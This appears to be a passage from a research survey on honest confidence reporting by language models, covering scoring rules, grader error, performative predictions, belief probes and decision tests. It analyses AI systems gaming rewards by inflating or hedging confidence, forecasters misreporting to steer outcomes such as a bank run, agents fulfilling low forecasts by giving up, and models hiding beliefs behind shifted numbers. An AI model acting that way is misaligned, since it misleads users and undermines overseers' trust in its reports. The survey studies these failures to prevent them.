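Training experiments on approval and confidence are less conclusive. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompts. Agreement earned 1 point, contradiction lost 1, and a noncommittal reply earned 0.2. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more. After 750 training steps, the expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version trained on ordinary correct answers.

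The difference of 0.006 from the original model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so it is not the collapse that the paper's title describes. Rescaling the probabilities using 200 other questions lowered the sycophantic model's ECE to 0.042, below the original model's 0.060 after the same treatment.

The result is also a poor test of the formula $p+c/2$. The reward contained no scoring rule, so there was no optimum between honesty and approval. It favored confident words, while the test measured the probabilities that the model assigned to options A to D. A model could learn to write "definitely" without changing those probabilities. The test questions also contained no planted answers. The training may have been too weak, since the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training.

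Sahoo also cites earlier studies in which models were less well calibrated after training on human feedback. This could be because raters approved of confident replies, but such training changes many other things at the same time.

### When the model learns to predict the grader

A wrong answer key distorts confidence even if nothing else depends on the report. Suppose a grader marks 10% of answers the wrong way round, whether they are right or wrong. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then receives a "right" mark with probability

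$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p.$$

As with misrecorded outcomes in forecasting, this report also has the best expected score. For a belief of 0.99, the report is 0.892. Errors in only one direction have a different effect. The last column of the table describes a lenient grader that accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones.

| Chance of being right | Best report, 10% of marks reversed | Best report, lenient grader |
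|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 92% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 99.2% |

The random errors make the model underconfident about likely answers and overconfident about unlikely ones. The lenient grader makes it overconfident throughout, especially about the answers least likely to be true. In both cases the model learns to predict the grader's verdict. Its report is its best estimate of the event the developer scores, so it isn't hedging, but a user who reads the report as the chance that the answer is true will be misled. A developer who knows the error rates can invert the formula to correct the report, turning 89.2% back into 99%.

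Grader error can also make clipping, the usual guard against huge losses under the log score, look like an improvement. Suppose a model reports 99.9% for answers that really have a 99.9% chance of being right, and the grader marks 10% of them incorrectly. Each answer marked wrong scores −6.9, so the average log score is −0.70. Clipping the reports to 90% raises the average to −0.33. With a perfect answer key, the honest reports would score better, averaging −0.01 compared with −0.11 for the clipped ones. With the faulty grader, clipping changes the Brier score much less, lowering the average loss from 0.101 to 0.091.

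A gain from clipping can therefore mean that the model is overconfident or that the answer key is wrong. The developer can find out which by rechecking a sample of the rejected answers in which the model was most confident.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect even when every recorded outcome is correct. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting collection, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers because only one of the possible outcomes could already be known when the collection was made. A model trained on such questions may learn how they were chosen as well as how the world works.

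### When only first place counts

A prize for the top scorer alone favours extreme forecasts even with only one question. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and nine of them report 70%. If the tenth does the same, all ten share first place. If the tenth reports 71%, they win outright if the event happens, which they believe has a 70% chance. The exaggeration raises their expected Brier loss by only 0.0001. The others have the same incentive to go slightly further, so the reports move towards 100%. Lovén and colleagues cite work by Witkowski and others that finds this push towards extremes in forecasting competitions.

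More questions help only if their outcomes are largely independent. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. A contestant who honestly reports 50% every time has a Brier loss of exactly 0.25. A gambler who picks a side for each event and gives it 70% has an expected loss of 0.29, and beats the honest contestant only about 2% of the time if the events are independent. If all 100 depend on one election, the gambler wins half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that a language model could top a forecasting benchmark this way.

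If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a set of related questions, the winner may be a version whose forecasts happened to be biased toward the actual outcomes, even without any deliberate gambling. Testing the winner on later, unrelated events would show whether its score was due to luck.

Even when the scoring rule is proper, training can reward an answer for beating the other sampled answers. GRPO does this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so a small lead counts as much as a large one.

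### Telling hedging from honest uncertainty

A report of 60% might be an honest estimate, an honest mistake or a hedge, and calibration data cannot show which. A model that honestly overrates itself by 10 points reports the same numbers as one that estimates its accuracy correctly but has learned to add 10 points for approval.

The experiments on people suggest that a better test would keep the question and the evidence fixed and change only the other payoff. An honest report should not change. For a trained model, a developer could use a Brier reward with confidence bonuses of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in otherwise identical runs. If the model learns to give the report that maximizes its expected reward, its confidence on the same questions should be 5 percentage points higher with the 0.1 bonus than with no bonus, and 10 points higher with the 0.2 bonus.

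Of the distortions described here, the contest effect has the clearest support from training, which comes from comparing GRPO with and without the division. The evidence for a bonus at an approval bar comes from selecting among finished replies rather than from training. The effects of grader error in the table are calculated, although Paleka and colleagues found errors in the outcomes used to score forecasts.

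The formula for a confidence bonus has also been derived but not yet tested. Lovén and colleagues did not train a model, and Sahoo's reward had no scoring rule. RL-ARC comes closest to a test because its extra penalty also moves the best report, but a shift of about 3 points is too small to separate from the other effects of training.

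## Predictions that change the outcome

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score can still gain by misreporting if the report changes the event's probability. The proof that a rule is proper assumes that this probability stays fixed as the report varies. J. McCarthy stated this assumption openly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption often fails. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that is predicted to be fastest but becomes congested when many drivers follow the prediction.

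A prediction is performative if making it changes the probability of the event it is about. Write $f(q)$ for the event's probability after the forecaster reports $q$. A report is a fixed point if $f(q)=q$, so that it is still accurate after the forecaster makes it. At least one fixed point exists if small changes in the report cause only small changes in the probability. If the probability jumps, there may be none. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%, and a wave comes exactly when they don't. A forecast above 50% prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen, so no forecast is accurate.

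### Why a false report can score better

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance of a petrol shortage. Drivers who read a high number fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. After a report of $q$, the probability is

$$f(q)=0.2+0.4q.$$

The only accurate report is 1/3, because $0.2+0.4\times\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. The expected Brier loss has the same two terms as before, with $f(q)$ in place of the fixed belief:

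$$f(q)\,(1-f(q))+(q-f(q))^2.$$

| Report | Chance of a shortage | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.400 |

Reporting 0% scores better than the accurate report, even though it tells drivers there is no risk when the risk is 20%. The inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the expected loss, but the report also calms drivers and makes the event more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.062. The total expected loss simplifies to $0.2+0.2q^2$, where $q$ is the reported probability, so it is lowest at $q=0$.

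Here the false report at least makes shortages rarer, but the incentive doesn't depend on whether the result is good. The uncertainty term is small whenever the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run. Their formula for the readers' reaction has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, with Brier losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Reporting 100% scores better than all three, because it causes a run with a probability of about 95% and the loss is only 0.054. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system built to maximize its long-term accuracy might likewise try to make the world more predictable.

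### How far the best report can be from the truth

Let $G$ be the convex curve of an honest forecaster's expected score. If the forecaster raises the report slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

$$G''(q)\,(f(q)-q)+f'(q)\,G'(q).$$

The first term is the usual pull towards accuracy. The other is the gain from moving the event to a probability where the curve is higher. At the best report between 0 and 1 they cancel, so

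$$q-f(q)=f'(q)\,\frac{G'(q)}{G''(q)}.$$

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is $f'(q)\,(q-\tfrac12)$. The error is therefore at most half the slope $f'$, which measures how strongly the report affects the event. In the petrol example the slope is 0.4, so the error can be at most 20 points, and the report of 0% reaches this limit.

The error is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or if $G'$ is zero there, which for the Brier score means a report of 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction $f$ is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the typical distance between the best report and the actual probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) was 0.10. These simulations drew the reactions at random, so they provide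 little evidence about how strongly real readers respond.

For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve $G$ whose slope $G'$ is small compared with its second derivative $G''$. If $G(q)=e^{Kq}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is $1/K$ everywhere. With $K=40$ in the petrol example, the best report is 35%, and the chance of a shortage after that report is 34%.

This accuracy requires very uneven penalties. The loss from a small misreport is proportional to $G''$, which with $K=40$ is about 485 million times larger at 75% than at 25%. A model trained on such a reward would learn almost nothing about events with a low probability, a problem the Beta(8,8) reward has in a much milder form. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with this kind of accuracy has penalties that differ exponentially between probabilities, so the problem is unavoidable.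 The designer also has to know a limit on how strongly the report can affect the event's probability.

If there are several fixed points, the exponential rule gives the highest expected score to the one with the highest probability. In the bank example, it would reward a forecast of about 90% and so encourage a run. The mirror-image rule would favour 10%, but to choose between the rules, a designer has to know in advance which outcome is bad.

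Oesterheld and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way outcomes might react to predictions at a given strength. When the prediction's influence is weak, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

### Retraining on the outcomes that forecasts cause

A developer can instead keep an ordinary proper rule and train the forecaster as if its forecasts did not affect outcomes. The developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, and trains the next version to predict those outcomes. In the petrol example, a first forecast of 50% leads to shortages 40% of the time, so the next version forecasts 40%. Later versions forecast 36%, 34.4% and so on, approaching 1/3. No version is rewarded for making shortages more predictable.

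The final forecast depends on the first one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 55% falls to 10%, and one of 65% rises to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting the forecaster pick the final forecast, since nothing optimizes the choice, although an unlucky starting point could still produce the bank run.

Retraining may also never settle on a forecast. If people react so strongly that $f(q)=1-q$, a forecast of 80% produces a frequency of 20%. Retraining then gives a forecast of 20%, which produces a frequency of 80%, and the forecasts alternate forever. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which naively updating models made them worse when their predictions affected outcomes, which is a particular concern in healthcare.

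### Audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a fine for misreporting. An audit is more likely to catch a forecaster whose report is far from the true probability, so the expected fine grows with the gap. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the report. The petrol example fits this model, with an original probability of 1/3 that moves 40% of the way.

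If the expected fine is $(q-\tfrac13)^2$, the best report rises from 0% to 27.8%. With a fine ten times as large, it is 32.7%. No finite fine brings it to 1/3, because reporting slightly below 1/3 gains more from influence than it adds to the fine.

Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and paying the forecaster a fixed amount minus the fine. The report then affects the payment only through the audit, so honesty is the best strategy. But the auditor needs to know how far the report was from the truth, and an auditor with that knowledge would have little need for a forecaster. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes some of this knowledge and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

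The audit also compares the report with the probability before anyone read it. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the event towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the candidate's chance is originally 90%, a forecast of 90% passes the audit, but the chance then falls to 64%. The forecaster is honest by Chan's standard but still misleads anyone who relies on the forecast.

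### Forecasts for each possible response

Boeken and colleagues study forecasts conditional on whatever links the forecast to the outcome, such as the action people take. In the Covid example, the forecaster reports a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and 0% with it. Both numbers are right whatever policymakers decide. The method requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the links it conditions on.

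Ordinary proper rules still fail here, because they can score only the forecast for the action taken, and nobody observes what the rejected action would have done. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds half the time, another succeeds a quarter of the time, and the user takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes the better action and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the user takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

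Boeken and colleagues propose two repairs. One rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the user, and adds a proper score too small to change which action is best for the forecaster to recommend. This requires the designer to express the user's goals as a number and to know the smallest difference in value between any two actions.

The other repair removes the reward for predictability from the score. Suppose $n$ separate outcomes follow the same forecast $q$, and a share $\bar a$ of the events happen. The forecaster's loss is

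$$(\bar a-q)^2-\frac{\bar a(1-\bar a)}{n-1}.$$

The expected value of this loss is $(f(q)-q)^2$, which depends only on the gap between the report $q$ and the resulting probability $f(q)$. In the petrol example, the loss is lowest at 1/3. The designer needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast, such as shortages in several similar towns, and a presidential election doesn't provide them. Every fixed point has an expected loss of zero. The forecaster who talked the user out of the better action would no longer gain from the lie, but wouldn't lose by it either.

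### Competing forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two or more forecasters make forecasts conditional on each possible action, and scores each forecaster by how much it beats the others. For each action, the user believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best on those forecasts.

In the same example, suppose a dishonest forecaster reports 20% for the better action while an honest rival reports 50%. The user still takes that action, and the dishonest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.09 higher than the rival's. If the dishonest forecaster instead reports an inflated 60% for the worse action, the user takes that one, and the gap in expected loss is 0.12. Steering the user to a more predictable action gives the dishonest forecaster no advantage, because it improves both forecasters' scores equally.

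Hudson proves that in equilibrium the user always takes the best action and is told the true probabilities of its outcomes. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know these probabilities. It also requires a sufficiently detailed list of actions, since a forecaster could still influence anything the list leaves open. A further theorem shows that a scoring rule which treats all outcomes alike can achieve this result only if the scores are zero-sum, so a developer is unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

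The experiments used a simulated task with eight actions and eight outcomes, and no language models. Hudson included the prediction's effect on the user's choice when calculating the training updates, which made influence easy to learn. Without competition, the models became most accurate about the actions they steered the user towards. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off early. With competition, accuracy and benefit both kept improving. Competition between two differing predictions from one model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, faster than training in which predictions had no influence.

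### Taking the choice away from the forecaster

An accurate forecaster may still be able to choose between several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks a system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. The system's choice of number therefore helps determine whether the company succeeds.

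One response is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that the founder will read the answer, so it describes a situation that won't occur. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, this set is the range between the probability with no forecast and the self-fulfilling probability that repeated forecasting would reach. The rule leaves the system no choice about what to report, but the range may be too wide for the founder to act on. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists but has not tested the idea on a trained model.

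*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor only on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its published answers never act as a reward. Separate, inspectable code controls whether an answer is released. The paper's argument that such training rarely produces a dangerous predictor is also purely theoretical, and depends on dangerous predictors being rare among those that training could produce.

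### When language models could learn to influence events

Training can reward a model for influencing the outcome it forecasts only if the event has not yet resolved and people see the forecast in time to act on it.

Even then, much depends on how the developer compares replies. Suppose a model gives two replies to the petrol question, 0% and 33.3%. If the developer publishes each in a different week and compares the scores, the 0% reply does better, with an average loss of 0.200 against 0.222. Now suppose the developer publishes only one reply and scores both against what happens that week.

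| Published reply | Chance of a shortage | Loss of the 0% reply | Loss of the 33.3% reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.222 |

The accurate reply now scores higher whichever reply the drivers read. A more predictable week raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them, just as it doesn't between Hudson's competitors. Group-based training that scores all replies against one shared outcome should therefore do much less to teach a model to influence outcomes than training in which each reply has its own outcome.

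Hudson also lists several ways a model might come to influence the events it forecasts without being directly rewarded for it. A model that has learned to search for high-scoring answers might consider how each answer would affect the event. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best live scores, some of which scored well by influencing events. A model trained only on past events might keep pursuing a good score in a setting where its forecasts can change the outcome. None of these has been shown in a language model forecasting outside events.

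An agent that predicts its own success before acting can make its forecast come true more directly, by stating a 0% chance and then giving up. Unlike a model that writes a wrong answer and a low confidence in one reply, the agent has many steps after the forecast in which to fulfil it. Each attempt also has its own outcome, so the protection that a shared outcome provides is missing.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Qwen2.5-7B carried out household tasks in a text simulator called ALFWorld. At every step, it wrote an action and the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Four versions of the training compared six attempts at each task and rewarded both success and a good score for the stated probabilities.

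The agent succeeded in 20.1% of attempts before training and in 18.9 to 20.3% afterwards, so there is no sign that it learned to fail on purpose. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this came from learning that most attempts fail, since its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8 and 16%. But its confidence in the first three steps also became better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This was mainly because the agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail.

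The experiment gave the agent little reason to sabotage itself. In the simplest version, each step earned 1 point for eventual success along with one Brier term, the same safe weighting as in RLCR. A stricter test would double the Brier term, so that the agent would score higher on most of its tasks by giving up. Researchers could also replace the agent's stated confidence with a random number partway through an attempt and check whether a low number makes it fail more often.

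The simplest version contained another distortion, a small bonus for confidences near 50%. With the weights Hathidara used, the best report for an event with probability $p$ is about $0.14+0.71p$. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so the best reports would be about 13 points too high on average. The measured ECE was 0.115, close to this prediction, while the two versions with a different bonus had an ECE of about 0.05. This is some evidence that training can reach the shifted optimum created by a confidence bonus, though each version had only one run.

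Language models can learn to change their behaviour to fit what they have said about it, at least when developers reward this directly. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe how it handles certain kinds of requests, then rewarded agreement between the descriptions and its actual replies. When they trained only the replies, the share of harmful requests that got through on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%. The descriptions were rules, not forecasts of success, but the reward has the same loophole as a self-fulfilling prediction, because a model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Naive training often drifted towards the vague claim that the model always follows the principle "be safe", and the researchers needed extra rewards and restrictions to prevent this.

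In their other experiment, the model simulated flips of named coins with different biases, then stated each coin's probability of heads. The reward was the log score of that probability on the model's own flips. An accurately described fair coin scores −0.69 per flip, while a coin that always lands heads, described as 100% heads, scores a perfect 0, so the model could increase its reward by making its flips more predictable. Pres and colleagues avoided this incentive by rewarding only the stated probabilities and keeping the flips close to their original pattern. The stated probabilities then moved much closer to the model's behaviour, including for coins left out of this training.

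## Whether the stated number expresses what the model believes

When Pres and colleagues asked a model for the bias of its simulated coins, they could compare its answers with its flips. No such comparison exists for a model that gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease. Patients' outcomes can show whether the model's 30% claims are calibrated, but testing its honesty requires some account of what it believes.

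### Three criteria for a belief

Since nobody can pay a model for an honest report, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) suggests looking for something in the model that functions as a belief. Researchers have looked for it in models' actions, their internal activity, and the consistency of their answers.

A belief should guide action, as when someone who expects rain takes an umbrella. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a philosophical view that defines a system as having certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be predicted well enough by assuming that it holds them and acts rationally. But actions also depend on goals. A model that declines to diagnose a patient with a disease may assign the disease a low probability, or it may treat a false alarm as worse than a missed case.

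A model's beliefs might also be readable from its internal activity. Probes, small classifiers trained on that activity, can often separate true statements from false ones. But a probe may have learned something that coincides with truth in its training examples, such as how easily people can verify a statement online. Herrmann and Levinstein retested published probes that had been right over 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

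Finally, beliefs should be consistent with each other. A model that gives a 70% chance of rain should give a 30% chance of no rain. This criterion is too easy to satisfy, because answers about an imaginary world can be as consistent as answers about the real one. It can also be too strict, since people sincerely hold beliefs that are slightly inconsistent.

### Decisions that reveal more than the report

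Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. They described the same patient to a model in two separate conversations. In one, the model stated the probability of a condition. In the other, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred. They used the same four models and four clinical datasets as in their test of the squared-error prompt.

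The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decisions reveal about the patient. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill.

| Decision | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the condition | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Rule it out | 60 | 6 (10%) |

If the model really held the same 30% belief about all of them, only chance could make it treat them differently, and about 30% of each group would be ill. Here the decisions pick out the ill patients, so the model has used information that its number leaves out. In symbols, with $q$ as the stated probability, the test requires

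$$\Pr(\text{ill}\mid q,\text{decision})=\Pr(\text{ill}\mid q).$$

The comparison doesn't depend on the model's goals. A cautious model might diagnose fewer patients, but it couldn't choose the right ones without extra information. The comparison doesn't depend on calibration either, because it uses the actual share of ill patients at each stated probability.

All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. In the example above, adding the decision would reduce the squared error by 29%, from 0.21 to 0.15. The table gives the actual reductions, with the average across the datasets in the last column.

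| Model | All four datasets | 95% interval | Heart disease | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 9.9% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 22.4% | −0.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 14.6% | 15.4% |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, but a small percentage reduction in error can correspond to a sizeable difference between patients. Suppose half of the patients with a stated probability of 30% have a 40% chance of illness and the other half 20%, and the model's decisions separate the two halves perfectly. Taking those decisions into account would reduce the error by only about 5%. A 15% reduction would correspond to chances of about 48% and 12%.

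A model can also fail the test because its stated probabilities vary randomly, even if it isn't concealing its belief. The probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 varied by about 10 points between repeats of the same prompt. If a model's belief typically differs by 10 points from the number it writes, and the belief is more accurate, decisions based on that belief could reduce the error by up to about 5%. Random variation might therefore explain much of the result for these models. Averaging several reports for each patient before running the test would show how much.

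The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift steadily with the stated probability. If a model diagnoses 20% of the patients it gives low probabilities, it should diagnose at least 20% of those it gives higher ones. Deferral complicates this, because a model may defer most often in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues therefore sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and looked for any fixed set of values for the three actions that would make the average value rise from each group to the next. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six, including all four on diabetes, were consistent with choices that never shift the wrong way but sometimes stay the same. The remaining combination, Llama on children with fever, failed.

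Both tests are necessary. A model that writes random numbers and makes random decisions passes the sufficiency test, because its decisions contain no information about the patients. It fails the other test because its choices don't shift with its stated probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that passes both tests could be deceptive. If a model halves every probability before stating it, a report of 30% always stands for a belief of 60%, so the report loses no information and the patients stay in the same order. The model passes both tests and looks like an honest doctor who is unusually willing to diagnose. A model that adds 10 percentage points to every report to earn a confidence bonus would also pass, provided that few of its reports reach 100%.

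### One belief behind sixteen answers

Researchers can narrow down a model's goals by telling it what is at stake. Smolin and Wilder did this in some of the 16 questions they asked about each of 500 cases in three areas (screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments). In some questions, they asked for a probability. In others, they asked for a decision and told the model to act if the chance was above a third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet at 2 to 1 odds. A model that maximizes its expected payoff should switch decisions at a probability of one third in all three versions.

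The researchers assumed that all 16 answers about a case were noisy readings of a single hidden number, the model's belief. They inferred this number from some answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. They also worked well for kinds of decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit their statistical model. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

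Stated probabilities measured the model's inferred belief relatively well, especially in capable models. This is better evidence than a single pair of answers, because one noisy report no longer counts as a contradiction. But Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the inferred belief. If a model exaggerated every probability by the same rule, the inferred belief would be exaggerated too, and the mismatch with its decisions could look like a preference for one action.

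Their results also make it less clear that a model has one belief about a case. When they let a model reason for a while and then questioned separate copies of the conversation, they found that its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A model might therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations about the same patient and report each one honestly.

### Confidence and the willingness to commit

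*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the confidence models state in their answers with what they do with those answers. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it was given its answer again and chose whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it stated its confidence.

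In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence on a ten-step scale separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. It predicted the later decision better, by a median of 0.13. Kumaran also used the probability that each model had assigned to the option it chose, which predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 and predicted the decision about equally well. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted decisions better than it predicted correctness.

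Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of its correctness. This makes stated confidence less useful to people who want to know whether an answer is right, but it doesn't show that the reports are dishonest. People who trust their memory too much also act on it, and their sincere confidence predicts their choices better than it predicts the facts. If beliefs are identified by how they guide action, an honest but mistaken model would produce the same pattern.

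*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that internal confidence can affect what a model does. The researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The study also found that stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, but each helped predict when a model would abstain.

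Gemma's internal activity just before it answered explained much of the variation in both measures, and neither measure added much to what that activity could predict. So each measure seems to reflect part of a richer internal state, and it isn't clear which one an honest report should match. Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number fits capable models' judgments about outside events, so the difference in results may come from the models or the task.

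### Comparing the number with internal activity

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean that the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence, whether or not it matches the facts. This is close to honesty as defined here, but the result depends on how researchers measure internal confidence.

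Several studies have found internal signals that are more accurate than the stated number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), one direction in a model's internal activity had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy, even when nobody had asked for its confidence. Another direction controlled the model's stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles, so changing one had little effect on the other. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the probes nearly halved the calibration error and raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15.

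*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence in three models answering questions about future events.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

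When the Eternis model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that it "really" believed 70%. The probe ranked the forecasts no better than the stated numbers did, and it had been trained on thousands of graded answers to match its readings to how often the model was right. Recalibrating the stated numbers on the same answers might have reduced the error as much as the probe did.

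The result for GLM-4.5-Air is stronger evidence, because no rescaling of the stated numbers could have raised their AUROC. The probe still led by 0.11 after the researchers excluded replies whose reasoning already revealed a probability. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left a lead of 0.055, which could be due to chance. Even a clear lead shows only that the model's activity contains useful information. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents.

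Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the Eternis model's prompt, one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's reading usually moved in the same direction as the forecast, even in those 107 cases.

The available evidence suggests that training on a scoring rule brings a model's stated confidence closer to its internal confidence, rather than only lowering the stated number. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training reduced Llama 3 8B's average overconfidence from 52 points to 4.5, mainly by changing how the last stages of the network turn internal activity into a stated confidence. Wrong answers moved from high to low confidence, which wouldn't happen if the model had learned to subtract the same amount from every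 number. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also found that, after training on the log score, a probe of the model's internal activity had little or no advantage over its stated confidence.

A reliable reading of a model's belief still wouldn't show whether the belief is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes false facts that researchers implanted in models through further training. Probes for truth identified many of these as false but couldn't distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge. If the models had come to believe those plausible falsehoods, a probe for belief should give this result.

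### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from a squared-error loss. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

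On topics left out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the models wrote their confidence as a number before training, whereas a probe produced it afterwards. The training also left the adjusted network unable to answer the questions, so in effect a modified copy was judging the original model. The experiment shows what such a copy can learn about a model, but it doesn't show that the model would learn to state this information in words.

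The trained confidence often tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer instead of how often it was right. If the model gives $M$ options the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, its consistency is

$$1+\frac{\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln M},$$

which is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

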